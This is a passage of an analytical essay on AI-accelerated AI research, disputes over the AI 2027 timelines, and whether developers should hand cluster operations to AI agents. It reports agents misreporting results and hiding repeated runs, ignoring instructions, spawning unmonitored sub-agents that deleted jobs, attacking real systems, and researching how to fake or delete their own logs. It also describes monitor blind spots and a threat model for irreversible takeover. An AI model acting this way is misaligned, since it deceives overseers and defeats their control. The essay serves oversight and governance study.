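| 10 | 5.3 | 3.2 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 100 |

At a fiftyfold speedup, the two rules give almost the same result, so an observer who saw an AI developer moving seven or eight times faster could not easily tell which rule was right. The rules differ greatly for the later models in *AI 2027*. Agent-4's multiplier of 50 is impossible under the fixed-time rule in the table. Under the square-root rule, it would require 2,500 times the original labor. Agent-4's copies would supply that much for a company with 6,000 researchers, because they do as much thinking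 as 15 million people.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the square-root rule to estimate how much labor must have increased to produce a given speedup in progress. If AI has doubled the overall pace of progress at a company, algorithms must be improving more than twice as fast, because part of that progress comes from adding computing power, which AI has not sped up. She assumes algorithms are improving two to three times as fast, and squaring that range gives a fourfold to ninefold increase in labor. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she thinks the increase may have to be about tenfold after several months of faster progress.

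She means that each researcher would have ten days for every day that passes outside, which is much better than having ten colleagues. Anthropic staff informally estimated that their internal models gave them about a twelvefold benefit. The similarity of the two figures gives her model some support, but she describes her own as very uncertain, and the staff were estimating something that is hard to observe in one's own work.

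The acceleration could also stop if each improvement takes more work than the last, because AI would have to keep getting more useful just to maintain the new pace. Whether progress explodes or levels off depends on whether AI's usefulness grows faster than the difficulty of further improvements, and that can't be determined from either formula.

Training adds another delay, because a discovery improves the next AI only after someone has trained a model that uses it. If training takes a month, researchers working at 1,000 times the ordinary pace would get through about 80 years of ordinary research before the new model was ready. They could use some of those discoveries without retraining, but nowhere near all of them. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, has changed its model to account for this delay and says the change makes very fast takeoffs less likely. AI 2027's account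 of the months just before superintelligence looks much less secure than its account of the first superhuman coders.

### The argument over AI 2027's dates

In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, which examines the Timelines Forecast. The blogger thanks Lifland for checking the article for errors and apologizes for its length, explaining that each further look at the model turned up more problems.

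Much of the critique concerns the assumption that time horizons might grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10% less. All the doublings together, infinitely many of them, then take

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

On this curve, the AI can do tasks of any length after five years. It gets there on the same day whether it starts with one-second tasks or one-hour tasks. A modeler who chooses this curve has therefore largely chosen the date before looking at what any current model can do.

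Doublings might get easier. An engineer who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, whereas going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may take new skills. That is a reason to expect some speedup, but titotal complained that the projections used this particular curve without justifying it. titotal also argued that the projections left out important variables, and that the more elaborate of the two methods was worse than the simpler one.

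Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal had found a few mistakes and some poor explanations, most of which they would fix, and they paid a $500 bounty. They did not accept that the critique overturned their main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. titotal thought that Lifland's updated model dealt with some of the objections but that most still stood.

Both sides can be largely right, because "a serious possibility" is a modest claim. It holds as long as nobody can rule out a few more quick doublings followed by an AI good enough to replace engineers, even if growth is no faster than exponential. But the critique undermines the precise-looking curves, and a reader who took the scenario's March 2027 date as the output of a well-tested model would have trusted it too much.

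An update in May 2025 moved Lifland's estimates noticeably, though not greatly, later. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the earlier models had. One large reason was that it assumed less help from AI before coding was fully automated. Because the first multiplier dominates the example above, a change in the expected amount of early AI help would move the dates by years.

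The group later compared its scenario with events and found that they were moving about 70 to 90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted. The scenario came out in April 2025 and placed its superhuman coder 23 months later. At the slower pace, the coder would arrive between about May and December 2027, and superintelligence between the spring of 2028 and early 2029. These dates are simple arithmetic and differ from the group's own forecast. For most of the period the group checked, AI 2027 had extended existing trends, so its accuracy there does little to confirm the later, self-accelerating part. The group's current forecasts also assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, which leaves out a deliberate slowdown.

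### What agents do with an open question

METR's tasks have clear right answers, but researchers more often have to decide what is worth trying and then recognize when it has failed. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work by giving them the central questions of two unpublished papers, so that they could not look up the answers, and having the papers' authors grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect changes in the data that a certain kind of model receives.

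The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, GPUs and full web access. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They liked the literature reviews and some minor findings, and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled the reviewers' own. But the agents had dropped those hypotheses after small, weak tests and presented the failures as results. One reviewer called it "highly non-scientific" to conclude from a few failed signals that no usable signal existed.

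On these two projects, poor judgment held the agents back well before a shortage of computing power could. Each agent left more than half of its model budget unspent, and one planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. A separate copy of the model reviewed the drafts and never recommended acceptance. The agents needed to rethink the research, but they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.

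Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were grading, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kapoor and Narayanan, who worked on the study, had also already argued publicly that AI's effects would arrive slowly. But the team collected predictions from twelve collaborators beforehand, and the median estimate was a 30% chance that the agents would get a weak acceptance. The team also found similar failures when it repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers don't know how much of a leading company's progress depends on open-ended research. If most of it comes from raising well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal even if they can't write a good paper.

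*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test closer to that kind of work. The research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a better method of post-training, the stage that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of data. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent method invented by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen that method or had internet access.

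On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the evaluators compared results after similar amounts of time. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that luck would produce a better score, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Sol left its repeats out of its report, and Fable 5 mentioned its own only in passing.

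The human method was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing it from memory, without disclosing this, and still did not match the original. Carrying out an idea well was evidently a separate difficulty from having it. This was only one invention in one area, so a model might do better on another. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

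The misleading reports may matter more for a data center than the low scores. If people have to check every result, their checking limits how much the work can speed up. A company could go faster by checking less, but it would then be relying on reports like Sol's.

Epoch has also tested AI on its own staff's work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used the standards they would apply to an employee. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*), but they failed every task, since a manager would have sent all the work back. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding about the models it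 was testing.

In the next round, in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that again none of six models met the standard. Claude Fable 5.2 met 82% of the requirements on average and GPT-6.2 Astra met 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and stuck with their first attempts. If the two rounds are comparable, the best score rose by 17 points within weeks. The last requirements may be the hardest, however, so the scores may overstate how close the models are to automating the work. Epoch had already removed one task, making basic charts, after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable ones on most first tries, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

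### How much faster research already goes

AI works alone in these tests, but at a company it works with people who can supply the judgment it lacks, and the evidence there looks quite different. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks, ending in late October 2026, examining how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, staff and computing power. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main finding, that scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

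The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current effect to AI. Much of the evidence again comes from tasks with clear answers.

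METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, so outsiders cannot check it. METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, notes that the redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to settle the dispute over computing power. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

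He also concludes that progress is several months ahead of AI 2027. This can be checked roughly. Since the scenario's multiplier applies to only half of progress, a doubling of overall progress corresponds to a multiplier *m* for which

0.5*m* + 0.5 = 2

and *m* is 3. OpenBrain reaches 3 in January 2027, and Anthropic would have got there by October 2026. But if AI caused only 80% of the acceleration, *m* falls to 2.6. Starting from the estimate of 1.4 for all developers, it falls to about 1.6, close to where OpenBrain was in early 2026. So the same study can put reality ahead of the scenario or well behind it. The middle of the range favors Mowshowitz, and surprised some experts. Greenblatt, who had studied such questions for years, expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

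An AI that fails as an independent researcher can still double a company's pace of progress. Suppose that AI speeds up 61% of research work fiftyfold and leaves the rest unchanged. The total speedup is 1 / (0.39 + 0.61/50), or about 2.5, which is roughly how much Cotra thinks algorithmic progress would have to speed up for overall progress to double. The unchanged 39% could be the judgment that agents lacked in the tests by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues. If nothing else can make up for poor judgment, progress could hardly go any faster until AI improved at it, since even doing the 61% instantly would give a speedup of only 2.6. If better engineering can partly make up for it, for example by testing many more ideas, the pace could keep rising. Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks and rated how far AI automates each one, which could eventually show which is happening.

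The premise about institutions has already had a small test. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is the plausible cause. In a securities filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and saw only the public version, read the report that week and thought Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If they had, the people responsible for watching for the change took months to agree that it had happened, when progress was only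 about twice as fast as before.

### Operations could come before research

A developer can let AI run a cluster before it automates research, because the two jobs need different skills. A researcher has to decide whether an idea is worth a month of work, while an operator can usually find out within minutes whether a job is running. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested were bad at the researcher's job and good at the operator's. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. The agents resolved every obstacle but one, a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected agents to get stuck on errors.

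The same agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how many pages to write. Such lapses get a research paper rejected, but on a cluster an agent that ignored its instructions could exceed its share of the machines or restart one that somebody had told it to leave alone. A time horizon based on success half the time is a poor guide to such work, because operators have to succeed far more often than that. Even at 99.9% reliability, an agent that made 10,000 changes a day would get ten wrong. Engineers who keep online services running similarly distinguish between trusting an agent to summarize complaints about an outage and trusting it to fix one, according to The Next Platform's *SREs To AI Agents* (2026).

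Data center engineers might at first approve an AI agent's changes in advance, then let it make easily reversed changes, such as moving a job to another machine, and review them afterward. Before letting it manage permissions and logs, they would need much higher reliability and some reason to believe its reports. None of this requires an AI that can do original research, so a skeptic who expects automated research in 2040 could consistently expect AI to run most cluster operations by 2028.

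An early hand-over would be safer in one respect, because a weaker AI could do less with its access. But permissions usually belong to the role rather than the model, and developers replace their models every few months. A company might give broad access to a model too weak to misuse it, then put a far more capable model in the same role without reconsidering the access.

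## Why a developer would hand over operations, and why it might not

An agent that can repair a cluster still needs someone to give it access. The delegation scenarios assume that a developer will grant it, and *AI 2027* spends little time on the decision. But companies often withhold access from people who have the skill to use it. A new administrator may be able to manage everyone's accounts and still have to ask a colleague to approve each change for a year.

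A developer might hand over operations because asking humans slows research, because a rival might do it first, because attackers move faster than human defenders, or because any employee with access could be a spy. These are good reasons to give an AI some authority, but weaker reasons to give it the unchecked access that makes the scenarios dangerous.

### The price of asking first

Suppose that a developer runs 3,000 agents on its cluster and each makes 20 privileged changes a day, such as altering a shared machine's settings or a job's permissions. (All the figures in this example are invented.) That comes to

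3,000 × 20 = 60,000

changes a day. If one person can review 100 of them in an eight-hour day, which allows just under five minutes for each, checking them all takes 600 people. Checking only the riskiest 2%, or 1,200 changes, takes 12.

Waiting for human approval could cost a developer more than salaries do. If an agent makes 20 changes a day, each approval takes an hour, and the agent does nothing else while it waits, then requiring approval for every change leaves it idle for 20 hours a day. Requiring approval for only 2% of changes reduces the wait to an average of 24 minutes a day.

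Suppose the developer has a two-month lead over a rival that requires no approvals, and that research slows in proportion to the waiting. If every change needs approval, research runs at a sixth of full speed and the lead is gone in about two and a half months. If only 2% of changes need approval, the lead lasts ten years. The estimate for full approval is too pessimistic, since a sensible agent would do other work while it waited, and idle agents matter less if chips are the main shortage. Even so, competition gives a company a strong reason to stop requiring approval for most changes, but very little reason to stop requiring it for the last few.

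Everything then depends on who picks the 1,200 changes. Say that ten of the day's 60,000 are dangerous.

| Who selects the changes for review | Dangerous changes that reach a person | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| People, using fixed rules | 9 of 10 | The rules cover nine of the ten |
| Nobody; the selection is random | 0.2 of 10, on average | Every change has a 2% chance of review |
| A separate AI | 8 of 10, or none | It recognizes 80% of them, or it is working with the agents |
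| The agents that make the changes | None | They are misaligned and label the ten as routine |

Each of the four arrangements uses 12 people and produces the same number of reviews, so a manager who looked only at staffing and output would see no difference between them.

Fixed rules look best in the table, but they may select too many changes for human review. If a tenth of all changes affect permissions, a rule that sends every such change to a person produces 6,000 reviews a day and needs 60 reviewers. A manager with a budget for 12 has to narrow the rule, and may well ask an AI how to do it. Anthropic already uses AI for a similar selection, though the cases are reviewed afterward rather than approved in advance. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on the company's August 2026 report, Claude models search records of internal AI use for worrying actions, and researchers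 then examine about 50 cases a week by hand.

### Attackers and insiders

An hour's wait for a human may be tolerable in research but not during a break-in. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its September threat intelligence report that attackers who adopt AI can work faster and against more of a target's systems, with fewer resources. If an intruder needs ten minutes to steal something, a human defender who wakes up after half an hour is too late to stop the theft and can only investigate it.

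But in those ten minutes, a defender mostly needs to stop things. An AI could be allowed to cut a connection, isolate a machine or suspend an account for an hour, with access returning automatically unless a person extends the suspension. It would not need permission to create accounts or edit logs.

Even this limited authority carries risks. An AI that can suspend any account can suspend the accounts of people who might overrule it, and an attacker who learned to trigger false alarms could use the AI to lock a company out of its own cluster. The company could exempt a few emergency accounts, but attackers would then have more reason to steal those. Repairs are even harder to limit, because they make lasting changes to the code that protects the system. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 handles both urgent responses and repairs, but its skill at urgent responses is a poor reason to let it make repairs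 without review.

The argument about insiders is stronger than it first appears. Take 2,000 employees with access to sensitive research, and assume that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing or selling some of it in a given year. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

With 100 employees, the number that Dean expected OpenBrain to have left by the end of 2027, it falls to about 10%.

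The AI that replaces the other 1,900 is an insider too. Anthropic counts both humans and AI systems as insiders in its plans for logging its AI development, which Mowshowitz quotes. If there is a 10% chance that the model is untrustworthy, the chance of at least one betrayal rises from 10% to about 19%. That is still far below 86%, so a security chief who considered only the likelihood of a betrayal would choose the AI. But a dishonest employee can usually take only what that employee can reach, while an untrustworthy model would hold 1,900 jobs at once, including some meant to catch dishonest insiders.

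### What developers let AI do on their own systems

Developers have disclosed that they use AI very widely on their own systems but, at least officially, give it narrower permissions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies. At Anthropic, Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that goes into the company's working software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Google, Meta and OpenAI also use agents internally, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from agents inside all four companies.

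An engineer can have an AI write every line of code and still decide which lines run, so none of this measures how much authority AI has. The engineer's control is weaker if AI also reviews the code, and Mowshowitz infers from the August report that humans no longer do most of Anthropic's internal code reviews.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, addresses permissions more directly. It covers Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model, which the company used for research, model training and security, sometimes with little human involvement. The model worked extensively as an autonomous agent, including on tasks that used computing resources, but according to the report it "does not have permission to manage access controls". The hypothetical agent, by contrast, controls both access rules and logs.

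Anthropic did not consider this enough. It listed six ways the model might cause serious harm, including running copies of itself inside the company without authorization, and wrote that it couldn't rule out any of them just by limiting what the model could do. Its judgment that the risk was very low also depended on evidence about the model's aims and on monitoring.

Security rules designed for people also make delegation harder. Two people have to approve access to Anthropic's model weights, and users of privileged cloud accounts have to re-authenticate every hour, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentary. A company that wanted to give an AI this access would have to decide whether a second copy of the same model counted as a second person, or else rewrite the rule. Mowshowitz expects leading developers to adjust their safety thresholds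 if a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, but also to be careful with a model that is plainly risky but technically below the threshold.

An agent can also end up with more access than anyone meant to give it. The August report describes an Anthropic employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started other agents that ran without the usual permission checks or monitoring. The company found out because one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to confirm this, as ai.rud.is notes. The company has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

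This came close to giving the agents unchecked access to a real developer's cluster, at least for a short time. It happened gradually, without the agents needing a plan to gain control or the employee needing a theory about why an AI should have it.

Distrust of the models gives a developer another reason not to hand over operations. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic judged their actions misaligned but narrow: the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and some tried to stop. When researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely. Even a developer that doesn't suspect such a model of plotting has reason to keep it from changing access rules, because the model might well remove a restriction that kept it from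 finishing a task.

Developers sometimes act on such doubts. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model, limiting its use while the company strengthened monitoring and controls. OpenBrain could have taken an equivalent step in October 2027 by keeping Agent-4 but removing it from cybersecurity work.

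### The Amazon outage

In December 2025, a tool that customers use to track their spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, went down in one region. The outage lasted 13 hours, the *Financial Times* reported. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make some changes, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Decoder. Kiro normally needs two people to approve its changes, but Gizmodo reports that it was working this time with an engineer who had broader permissions.

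Amazon disputed the story and attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a manual change. The event affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also called the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Its denial was narrower in a later Financial Times article, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, where it said the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service".

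The two accounts of the December outage differ on whether to blame Kiro's choice or the access that made it possible. Amazon did not deny in its statement that Kiro made the changes, and the newspaper's sources did not dispute that the agent's permissions were too broad. Amazon's explanation is, if anything, more worrying for a data center, because a better agent in the same role would inherit the same permissions. Kiro officially needed prior approval from two people, but its actual authority depended on whose account it was using.

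Amazon responded to the outage by requiring a second person to review access to its live systems, so an outage can return authority to humans. But other pressures at the company favored giving AI more authority. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that Amazon had set a target for 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking them closely. Several engineers also told the newspaper that job cuts had left their units with more urgent incidents each day. Teams that busy have more reason to let an agent make changes and less time to review them.

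This was one small outage at a cloud company, so it is weak evidence of how an AI developer would respond to a large one on a training cluster. A large one would at least raise the question of who pays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey AI legislation. Under such a standard, a company whose agent deleted a customer's system would struggle to defend having no review.

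Liability has less effect inside a developer's own cluster. If an agent ruins a training run, the developer is the main victim and has nobody to compensate. If the agent does something far worse, such as helping to take control of the company, there may be no court case afterwards. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability but think it would not be enough without regulation.

### Whether competition can be restrained

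A company might accept all these risks if it fears its rivals. Each company may do better by racing no matter what the others do, even if all of them would prefer a slower race. This situation is known in game theory as a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios applied the term to AI labs in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Many people inside the companies agree with that description. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies have signed, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but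 it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

A frightened company can evidently resist this pressure for a while, though it is harder to stop before anything has gone wrong. OpenAI had paused its own model training that same month, after its agents broke into Hugging Face and another company. Mowshowitz puts the pause at two weeks and remarks that the United States did not lose to China as a result.

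In the autumn, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model from November to January, at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). A commenter there wondered whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway.

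Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares jumped on the news. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it counts slightly against the idea that investors punish every act of restraint.

The announcement was part of a longer argument by Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He opposes a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He relies instead on a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and others copy it to compete for staff and customers. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of some practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This strategy works best for the company in the lead, and Amodei admits that staying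 in the lead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race to advance AI as well as the race to the top, and that its standard for responsible practice is still far too low.

Amodei also wants laws that bind everyone. One would make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days.

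*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects for the AI Futures Project. In the group's model, the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because research continues in the meantime, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Waiting periods have a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) also uses the group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence, so the two analyses are not independent.

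| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 in Lifland's estimates | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

These estimates assume that developers observe the waiting period for each new model, which makes the total delay longer than a single wait. The total is shorter than the sum of the waits because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude would be needed after self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, more than twice Gould and Bostock's figure. He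 compares Anthropic's offer to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers per hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

Lifland would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing its lead. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low will take many years. Amodei (2026) wrote in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that even an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he also says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By his figures, the United States could not take the full two years unless China cooperated or could be slowed down. He proposes talks to secure cooperation and export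 controls on chips to slow China down, but no single company can bring about either.

The waiting period would also do little to limit what an AI can do on a cluster. Anthropic's promise covers research aimed at making future models more capable, so the company could use a new model for network defense or repairs the day it finished training. Other parts of Amodei's proposal address the problem more directly. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began using a new frontier model internally, and the government could block that use. Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as an employee, as METR and two other organizations now have at Anthropic.

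Rival companies might find it easier to agree on what AIs are permitted to do than on how fast to develop them. A rule that no AI may change the access rules or logs of the cluster it runs on would slow each company far less than a pause, and an embedded evaluator could check compliance. The evaluator would have to test what the agents could actually do, because the official approval process failed to stop agents at both Amazon and Anthropic.

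## What human oversight remains after the hand-over

In the worst scenarios, a developer's formal right to take operations back from an AI is worthless by the time anyone tries to use it. The argument that a hand-over could become irreversible has four premises:

- Administration: the AI administers the systems that record and limit its own actions.
- Other checks: whatever else might expose or stop the AI fails.
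- Aims: the AI's aims conflict with the developer's.
- Withdrawal: people can't remove the AI's access in time, or can do so only at a cost they won't bear.

If all four premises are true, people can't take operations back and the AI won't return them. An AI that shared the developer's aims would give up its access when asked, so only a fault could make the hand-over permanent. If someone else controlled the permissions, the developer could remove the AI's access whether or not it cooperated. However, the premises aren't independent, because an AI that administers the logs can make other checks fail, and it has a reason to do so if its aims conflict with the developer's.

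### Separate administrators and independent records

The premise about administration does not hold if the developer withholds certain permissions from the AI, as Anthropic did when it gave Claude Mythos Preview no permission to manage access controls. The AI can then ask for wider access, but only a separate administrator, who does not otherwise run the cluster, can grant it.

For this to work, the AI must not be able to access the administrators' own accounts, which is difficult to ensure if it also repairs the machines they log in from. The administrators also need to understand what they are granting, but if the AI knows the cluster far better than they do, it will often be their only source of an explanation.

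Independent records are copies of the logs on a system where the AI can add entries but not change them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a good reason to keep them. During a security test in July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents also extensively researched how to fake, edit or delete the records of their own work, because they wrongly believed that the test's automatic scorer would check how they had got their answers. They built working prototypes of some of these methods. An AI that administered a cluster's logs could fake, edit or delete them with its ordinary permissions.

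Accurate records are useful only if someone reads them. Four Claude models took part in the break-ins during Anthropic's security exercises. The company had told the models they were offline, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR.

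The company then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. At five minutes each, one person would have needed about 380 years of full-time work to review them. The review found no other incidents as serious. Nobody had tampered with these records, but the company still took seven months to find one of the break-ins. It also had to rely on a Claude model to look for misconduct by other Claude models.

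### Whether other checks would fail

Some checks fail even when no AI is trying to defeat them. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters were not running on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the company had not noticed. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary, describes another episode, in which a dashboard was green and nobody opened the notebook for three days. If people overlook faults that nobody is hiding, they would find it much harder to notice one in a system whose status page the AI maintains.

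AI monitors can read far more than people can. Anthropic tested two of its monitors on three of the break-ins. One checks each action before it happens and can block it, while the other reads the records afterward.

| Model in the incident | Actions the blocking monitor would have stopped | What the later review would have found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | Almost nothing: it flagged about 1% of actions |
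| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | The attack: it flagged about 50% of actions |
| An unreleased research model | 7% | The attack, but probably only because the model remarked on the harm it had caused |

The later review judged the attack harmless because Mythos 5 had written that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor the model's instructions, actions and results without its reasoning, the share of flagged actions rose from 1% to about 50%. But without the reasoning, a monitor would probably have missed the research model's attack. Two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without it, would have caught all three.

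Anthropic has since built monitors that stop such behavior as it happens, and they reliably catch these incidents. That counts against the premise that every other check would fail, though passing a test on known incidents is easier than catching a new kind. The company also has filters against hacking that would have ended all three sessions, but it leaves them off during security exercises because they flag so much of the work. A developer whose AI ran security operations would have the same problem, since looking for weaknesses in a network is part of the job.

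Agents could also check each other's work. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500.

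The researchers chose goals that no program could meet together. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so a program had to treat at least 27. Even one that treated nobody else would have cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

per patient. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and the researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times to see what they chose.

When Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, worked in teams of copies, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower than when it worked alone. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A developer that tests only one copy of a model therefore can't predict how safely a team of copies will behave.

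The teams' main problem in the sepsis task was that nobody took responsibility for the whole program. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and those that did discover it were less likely to fix it. Across all five models, single agents outscored teams by 24 points, but the gap fell to 4 once Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for these three behaviors. The explanation worked less well for news recommendations, where it consistently accounted for part of the gap for only one model.

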